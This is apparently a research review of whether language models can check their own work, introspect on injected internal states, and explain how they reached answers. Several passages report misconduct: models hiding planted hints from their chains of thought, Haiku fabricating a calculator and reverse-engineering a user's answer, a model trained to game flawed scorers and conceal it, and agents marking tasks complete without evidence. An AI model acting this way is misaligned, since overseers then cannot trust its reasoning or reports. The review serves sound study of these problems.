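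In the final test, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones to fix the flaws it had found, repeating this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

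According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for all fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the model usually found the real flaws in its other proofs. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to check its own work. But the test had only 24 problems, from three competitions, and the model fully solved all but 4, which leaves too few failures to estimate the soundness error. The 64 checks are also not independent, because the same model runs them all and will miss a flaw it cannot detect every time. If the checks were independent, a flaw would almost never pass all 64, even if each check had a 50% chance of missing it.

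### When self-checking works

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in the tasks. A model can check a written proof step by step, but to check a short answer about a medical image it has to solve the original problem again. Jin and colleagues found that five of their models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

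Instructions such as a word limit are easier to check. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four mid-range models decided whether to accept corrections that a program had confirmed. Acceptance rates differed by 5.1 percentage points between models that had written the draft and models that had not. This was within the margin of error, but the experiment could have missed a bias of up to about 13 points.

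Training accounts for another part of the difference. Jin and colleagues, Samanta and colleagues, and Kumaran and colleagues all used existing models without further training, while DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained on thousands of proofs to report flaws in its own proofs. Its results are therefore weak evidence about models without such training, or about subjects where nobody can supply reliable scores.

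A model that checks its own answer often repeats its original mistake, so a different model may be a better checker. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when judging the work of AI agents. On average, the models' mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

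Agents that work on a computer can also gather evidence by running tests, but they often do this badly. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the failed attempts of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, by main cause. For each model, 47% to 60% of failures came from stopping too early or from checks that were missing, wrong or too weak. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly checked too weakly, while GPT-5.3-Codex mostly skipped the check or did it wrongly. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) ran a small test in which an agent using Phi-4 reviewed its own plan but still marked tasks as complete without the required evidence. A separate program that required evidence for each task caught these cases.

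As of early October 2026, there seem to be no research papers reporting controlled experiments on self-verification in the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4), though the companies' own safety documents may contain some results. These models may check their own answers better than earlier ones, but the figures for older and mostly smaller models cannot show how much better.

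## A language model asked about its own internal states

Anyone with an answer key can check a model's judgment of its own answer, but there is no answer key for a sentence such as "I was thinking about bread", which describes activations that the user can't see. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can describe inner states convincingly whether or not anything in the network matches the description. To test such a description, researchers need a way to identify the state that doesn't rely on the model's report. They also need to agree on what counts as introspection, and they have proposed several definitions.

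### Competing definitions

Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations so that it keeps bringing up cats. After three sentences about cats, the model writes, "I seem to be preoccupied with cats."

This would count as introspection under the definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025), which requires an accurate report of an internal state and a causal process that links the state to the report. Here the altered activations caused the three sentences, and the sentences caused the report.

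Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, would not count this as introspection, because anyone who read the three sentences could say the same. They require privileged access, which means that the model must learn about its state through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this with hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behavior.

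Song and colleagues tested their definition on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so its effect appears only in the text. A model might still have an advantage over an outside reader, since it could compare the chosen tokens with those its own activations favoured. But models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated other models' temperatures, and another model that read the same text did just as well.

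Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its state:

1. *Accuracy:* the description is true.
2. *Grounding:* if the state were different, the description would change with it. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
3. *Internality:* the state affects the description from inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written. The report about cats fails here.
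4. *Metacognitive representation:* the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the description comes from that representation.

The fourth criterion excludes a case that passes the other three. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is true, although nothing in the model registered a thought about love before it produced the word. Lindsey has no direct test for the fourth criterion. He asks yes-or-no questions instead, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

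### Predicting one's own behaviour

Early tests of privileged access used models' behaviour, not their activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggested that it had information about itself that the records lacked.

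This task is much easier than exact self-prediction. The model predicts one property of a short answer, which it produces in a separate run that does not depend on the prediction, and it only has to be right more often than the model it is compared with. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, computing the start of its answer within a single pass. That would explain why it failed to predict properties of longer answers, where it did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. It also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway it.

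In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether 21 open models use their own knowledge of grammar when asked about it. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure this knowledge directly and compare it with the model's reply to "Is this sentence grammatical?" If a model uses its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but the study found no such advantage.

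This suggests another explanation for Binder and colleagues' result. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its predictions about what "a model" would do fit its own behaviour best. An exact copy on another computer would presumably predict that behaviour equally well without access to the original's run. Lindsey accepts that a model has a special advantage in using its own learned concepts, but he prefers to call this self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to current states.

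Later comparisons have gone both ways:

- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations that models gave of their own behaviour helped to predict it more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones.
- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both themselves and the other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.
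- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records, reached 0.28.

The last result might only mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is a better analyst. But the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, so the useful information seems to have been in the records.

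A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey describes, makes a better case for self-knowledge. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The model could state those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the controls but note that the model may have been reporting knowledge stored during training, without access to what it was doing at the time.

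### Concept injection

To test access to a current state, an experimenter can create the state. Lindsey did this in nine Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was the newest. For the word "bread", the procedure is:

1. Record the activations at one layer just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread." Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector v that stands for bread.
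2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and replies, add v to the residual stream at the chosen layer, multiplied by a strength α. In the notation used earlier, h(i, ℓ) becomes h(i, ℓ) + αv.
4. Have another model judge the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought *before* naming it.

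The order in step 4 matters because of internality. Once the model has written "bread" for no apparent reason, it can infer that something is wrong by reading the word.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection. If half of all trials have an injection and the model detects 20% of them, a "no" lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%.

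Success depended heavily on the layer where the concept was injected, peaking about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting a thought, or reported the thought only after its own output had revealed the concept.

The model usually didn't report a weak injection, and a very strong one dominated its reply. When Lindsey injected "dust" too strongly, the model claimed to see a speck of dust. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but even then the model could deny detecting an injection while the concept affected its text. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

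To check whether an injection simply makes the model say "yes" more often, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought because answering yes lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept after answering no, and the model still detected 18% of the injections.

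Other controls show how limited the ability is. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect. At that strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, naming words such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror" that it had probably made up. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Lindsey also warns that the models added unverifiable details, such as a feeling of intrusion, to their correct reports.

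### Did you mean to say that?

A token's stored activations do not show whether the model chose it. However, another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that Opus 4.1 compares tokens with what its earlier activations favoured.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. So the model's answer depended on what its activations had held before the word appeared.

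The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, compared with two thirds of the way through in the main experiment. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

The model also made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Its claim that it had intended the word reflected its earlier activations but was false, because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the "intention". A report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

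### Removing the injection before the question

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so it might disturb the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before asking the model about it. They injected a concept into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while it processed the opening message and a fixed reply. The text was the same in every trial, so the only trace of the injection was in the stored keys and values.

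At first the model seemed to have no access to that trace. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can read its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the network's final readout step at intermediate layers to see how probable each answer was at that point. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having inner states, but they did not test this.

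The model could also pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The researchers shuffled the list each time and the model answered with a number, so a bias toward saying the word would not have been enough. But the injected pattern might have made the model favor the matching item without recognizing that someone had injected the concept.

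The meaning of a "yes" depends on the prompt. When the added document was a poetic text, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with an injection. When asked only whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", the model did well with almost any document, and best with meaningless filler text, but it could answer that question just by having the concept active. The document about introspection had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

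The model's answers to obvious questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, hardly changed after an injection. Its answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in some conditions by more than its answer to the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general loss of confidence.

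### Mistaking other oddities for injections

Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments test privileged access, since only the activations reveal the injection. They dispute this for experiments in which researchers sort sentences into two groups by a model's activations and the model learns to predict the group of a new sentence. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model, so the task does not require access to activations.

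They have a different objection to Lindsey's design. In each of his trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

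When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could only report an injection or nothing, their results on ordinary trials were like Claude's, but they also frequently reported an injection when the oddity came from the prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, "the text was manipulated". Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

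This failure is striking because the instruction to be obsessed was in the prompt, so a person reading it could have given the right answer without any introspection. It suggests that these models cannot tell what caused an unusual state. It is weaker evidence about whether they detect the state, since an instruction to be obsessed with cats also changes the activations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Some of the answers may also reflect only a preference for one option.

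Their deeper objection is that accurate reports cannot establish introspection in a strong sense. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold might be right every time without representing anything about itself. They compare real introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain a description of the values it is using and act on that description. They conclude that current evidence doesn't establish this ability in language models, but say they have not shown it to be absent.

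### Ratings from 0 to 9

Users ordinarily ask about states that arose in the conversation, not ones that were injected. Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its states numerically, for example when assessing its welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, using a side branch that left the conversation unchanged.

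For comparison, the researchers built a probe for each state. For the happiness probe, they told the model to act happy or sad and found the direction in its activations that separated the two conditions. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction made the replies sound happier or more impulsive, as expected, so the probes measured something that affects behaviour.

The ratings hardly followed the probe readings. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe readings fell. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the reading just after the question explained 13.6%.

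Asking the model about its feelings shifted its activations, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. But a question about the length of the last reply caused a shift of the same size. Both questions asked for a number, so part of the shift may come from preparing to write a digit rather than from being asked about feelings.

When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the right way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend causally on these activations. But they do not single out the state being rated. The rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A rating of happiness might follow the probe for interest more closely than the probe for happiness. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only 27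 billion weights.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pattern for pain into language models. The pattern changed what the models wrote, and a simple classifier could detect it at the point where they formed their answers, but the models did not report it on their own. Training a small set of extra weights enabled them to report it without error. The information was therefore available before this training, but the models had no working route from it to a report.

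### Detecting a change and locating it

Singh and colleagues argue that progress will require evidence about what happens inside the network. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that components in the layers after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress later components, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different early components, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the network.

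The circuit does not seem to be a simple bias towards "yes". If one direction in the activations controlled the answer, subtracting concept A from concept B and subtracting B from A should push the answer in opposite ways, so at most one of them should produce a "yes". For pairs of easily detected concepts, both produced a "yes" 23.3% of the time.

The ability to detect injections appears late in training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Another open model, OLMo, distinguished the two kinds of trial only after it was trained to prefer better replies over worse ones. That training may also hide part of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to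 7.3%.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three smaller models a task that needs no judge. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with the label or "none". They score only the first token, so the model cannot learn anything from its own reply. The averages over six sets of labels were:

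| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. The models' rates overstate how well they handle a typical concept, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary round. The choice of labels also strongly affected the results. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials.

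The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Zou and colleagues copied the output of selected heads from one run into another and watched how the answer changed. They found two groups:

- *Gate heads*, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a position at all. The researchers selected 32 in each model, or 3% to 4% of its heads. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with those from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none".
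- *Router heads*, in a later layer, affect which position it reports. Each model had only one or two.

In another test, the gate heads received outputs from a run with the injection at one position, such as word 3, and the router heads received outputs from a run with the injection at another, such as word 7. The models named the position supplied to the router heads in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position supplied to the gate heads in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads instead received outputs from a run without an injection, supplying the router heads with a position did not fully restore the reports. The network can therefore contain information about where a change occurred and still answer "none".

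The gate heads also help explain why some concepts are easier to detect. Easier concepts changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as harder ones, but the heads' queries matched those changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as well. The model may fail to report even a strong state because the heads' queries match it poorly.

Zou and colleagues answer the objection about anomalies by arguing that detecting a change in one's own activations *is* introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They also found that the models did not reliably locate the concept word when it was put into the list without an injection. This shows that an odd word is not enough, although one is a milder anomaly than an instruction to be obsessed.

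The disagreement is now mostly about Lindsey's fourth criterion, that the model must represent its own state. Injection experiments provide good evidence that some of a model's reports depend on its activations and that no one could match them by reading the text alone, which is what Comsa and Shanahan, and Song and colleagues, ask for. They do not show that the model represents its own state. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that decides whether to ring and another that displays the room number, but nobody would say it represents itself. The circuits found so far in models could work the same way.

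It is also unclear how much the heads that detect injected concepts do outside these experiments, since concepts are not injected into models in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives a first indication from a model trained to report signals in its activations, where some of the heads that detected artificial changes also helped the model report naturally occurring signals. The overlap was moderate, and the result does not settle whether models without this training use these heads in the same way.

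## A language model that explains how it reached an answer

A process report is an account of how an output was produced. It claims more than a report of a single state because it covers a sequence of causes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares one such account with what the researchers could trace inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

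Inside the network, the researchers found two paths running side by side:

| | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit | The model's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | one number near 36, one near 60 | one number ending in 6, one in 9 | ones 6 and 9, tens 3 and 5 |
| Combination | a stored sum for numbers of about that size | a stored sum for those two digits | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1 |
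| Result | about 92 | ends in 5 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so 95 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't need to carry a 1. Its explanation is about half right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9. The arithmetic in the explanation is correct and proves that the answer is 95, but the explanation misdescribes how the model computed it.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models learn. Training adjusts the weights until the model gets sums right, by whatever method works. The model separately learns to explain sums, from texts in which people describe the method they learned at school.

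### Tracing the two paths

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for Haiku's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million "features". Only a few hundred are active at any one token, and many respond to something that people can name, such as numbers ending in 9. The tracing then went as follows:

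1. Run Haiku on the prompt and copy its attention patterns into the replacement. Add a correction wherever the replacement's activations differ from Haiku's.
2. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer, and drop the weak links.
3. Label the remaining features and group them by hand. For sums, the researchers plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.
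4. Suppress a group of features in Haiku itself and see whether the answer changes as expected.

In the last step, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the answer was 91.

The feature for "6 plus 9" also became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does addition and that its label is right.

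The evidence that the model does *not* carry the 1 is weaker. The corrections in step 1 have no interpretation, and the method takes the attention patterns as given, so either could contain a carrying mechanism that the method misses. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes.

The same computation may also have several true descriptions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. For the last digit, we can picture a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart. A 6 is at 216 degrees and a 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the mark for 5. A process report could truthfully mention stored sums or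 a dial, depending on the level of detail, but neither description includes a carried 1.

### People who explain their choices

Psychologists had found similar mismatches in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had played a part.

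In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide, but explained their choice by saying, for example, that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour. They cited experiments in which outside observers, given only a description of the situation, guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. Researchers now use the same comparison to test language models for privileged access.

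Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of the supporting experiments found clear evidence that participants did have access to those processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may accurately report the thought "this pair feels softer" without knowing that the pair's position prompted it.

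The percentages are also consistent with some of the denials being true. If position had had no effect, each pair would have received about 25% of the choices. Together, the two pairs on the right received 21 percentage points more than the expected 50%, so position must have changed the choice of at least a fifth of the shoppers, and may have changed all of them.

A later method avoids this problem by making the explanation false in each individual case. In the experiments in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them why they had chosen the one now in front of them. Most people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between the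 wording of these reasons and the wording of reasons for real choices, so the wording of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is true.

### When an answer needs the written steps

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, but a chain of thought comes before the answer. The model reads the chain as it generates more text, so the chain can be part of the execution trace, but only if the answer depends on it.

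A model can often solve a short problem without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active, followed by features for saying "Austin", before the model wrote anything. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas", it would have correctly described a step in its computation, but it would have taken that step without writing it down. The sentence would also have left out a second path, which led directly from Dallas to Austin.

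Longer problems can require a model to write down intermediate results. Suppose a table assigns each number from 1 to 1,000 another number, and the task is to start at one number and follow the table for 200 look-ups. If the model has no shortcut and needs at least one layer for each look-up, a 40-layer network cannot finish in one pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved general results of this kind in 2023. In their mathematical model, transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems that suit highly parallel computation. If they can first write out a polynomial number of steps, they can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

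Written steps leave out some of the computation even when the model needs them to reach its answer. If one line of a long calculation is "36 + 59 = 95", a reader learns the intermediate result but not the two paths that produced it. The text may also omit plans. In one of Haiku's rhyming couplets, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a second line ending in "habit" instead. They found similar planning features in about half the poems they examined.

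In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured how much a Claude model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. They also compared the model's answers with and without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

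A model's written reasoning can be invented when its answer does not depend on that reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. Haiku cannot compute that cosine. In one run, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. In another, the user said they had got 4, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Tracing its computation showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's written steps changed to lead to the new answer. On a similar problem with √0.64, which Haiku can compute, it found the root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

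### Planted hints

Tracing a single prompt takes a lot of work. An easier test is to give the model the same question with and without a hint. If its answer switches to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the switch, and a full account of the run would include it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was "(A)". The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

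In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, mention the hints they use. The prompts contained six kinds of hint, including a suggestion by the user and an answer placed in a file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The rates were lower on harder questions. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Rewarding a model for correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

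Other experiments with DeepSeek-R1 gave very different figures for how often it acknowledges hints. James Chua and Owain Evans found that it mentioned a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

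The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. If the chain includes the sentence "The user suggests C, so let me check C first," a keyword search would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a strict reader might want the model to say that the suggestion affected its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how the rate changes with the classifier used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning text with the final answer. A hint acknowledged in the reasoning may be missing from the final answer, which matters to users who see only that answer.

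A chain of thought that omits a hint can still be informative about the rest of the reasoning. Following the suggestion "I think it's C" takes almost no computation, so the model can do it without writing about it. Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this explanation in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models almost always wrote about them. A chain of thought is better evidence about difficult steps than about small influences. How informative it is may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning text is less useful for detecting what the model is doing.

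### Which internal states reach the words

Some internal states do affect a model's statements about itself. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features behind such apologies are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the apology features were weak or inactive, and Haiku answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the features for familiar names in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random.

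The answer "I don't know him" therefore normally depends on a real internal state, but that state is closer to familiarity than to knowledge. In another case, Haiku invented a paper and attributed it to a researcher, apparently because it recognised the researcher's name.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also match the traced computation. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease.

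This does not show that Haiku observed its own diagnosis. A medical textbook would give the same explanation, and the model may have produced it the same way it produced its account of carrying the 1. The standard explanation happened to match the computation in the medical case but not in the arithmetic one. To test whether the model is observing its computation or repeating a standard explanation, researchers could change the internal path while keeping the answer the same, and see whether the explanation changes too. Concept injection allows a similar test for single states.

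Training can also stop a model from reporting an internal state that affects its output. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to score well on flawed scoring systems, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. The training penalised any mention of these flaws, and the model did not disclose them when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

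### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training gives a model many examples of how people explain their answers, but hardly any correct descriptions of its own computation. Two teams tried to supply such descriptions in 2025.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet when choosing a flat. The weights the model said it used had a correlation of about 0.5 with those it actually used. The researchers then trained it to state its weights correctly for some kinds of choice and tested it on others, where the correlation rose to about 0.75. Squaring the correlations shows that the stated weights accounted for about 56% of the variation in the real ones, up from 25%.

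The improvement also carried over to preferences the researchers had not put in the model. They estimated these from the model's choices, and the correlation rose from a little under 0.5 to about 0.7. This result is more useful because users want to know about a model's existing preferences. As with the random weights, though, the model may be reporting knowledge stored during training.

Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what a feature represents, how a change to the activations would affect the output, and which parts of the input influenced the output. They used interpretability methods to get the correct descriptions. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. A model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests that models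 have some privileged access to their own workings, although the comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results.

Both approaches depend on the quality of the training descriptions. If a tracing method misses what attention does, a model that learns from its results will probably leave that out too. A model could also learn a better stock explanation. After training on traced sums, it might say "I estimated the size and looked up the last digit" about every sum, including those it had memorised. A good test therefore needs problems that look alike but the network solves in different ways, so no single explanation fits them all.

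### Models asked about their own architecture

Users also ask models how they work in general. In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) held ten sessions with each of six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Khadangi described an audience that included children and asked each model about its current limitations and the architecture it would prefer, then asked for more detail and finally for a complete diagram.

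The designs were very similar. Most had a lasting internal workspace, a variable amount of computation, separate memory, specialised components and a stage for checking results. GPT-6 Astra wrote that it could not inspect its full implementation, then specified a workspace with 128 slots and up to 32 rounds of processing. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed reading text as bytes, or groups of bytes, in all ten of their sessions.

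This agreement is weak evidence about how the models are built. The prompts mainly asked for an imagined successor, and several models labelled their designs as hypothetical. Nearly all the components of those designs already appear in published research. When Khadangi removed the children from the prompt, the designs varied much more, although the models' real architectures had not changed. He judged the similarity himself and does not say how many sessions he ran without the children.

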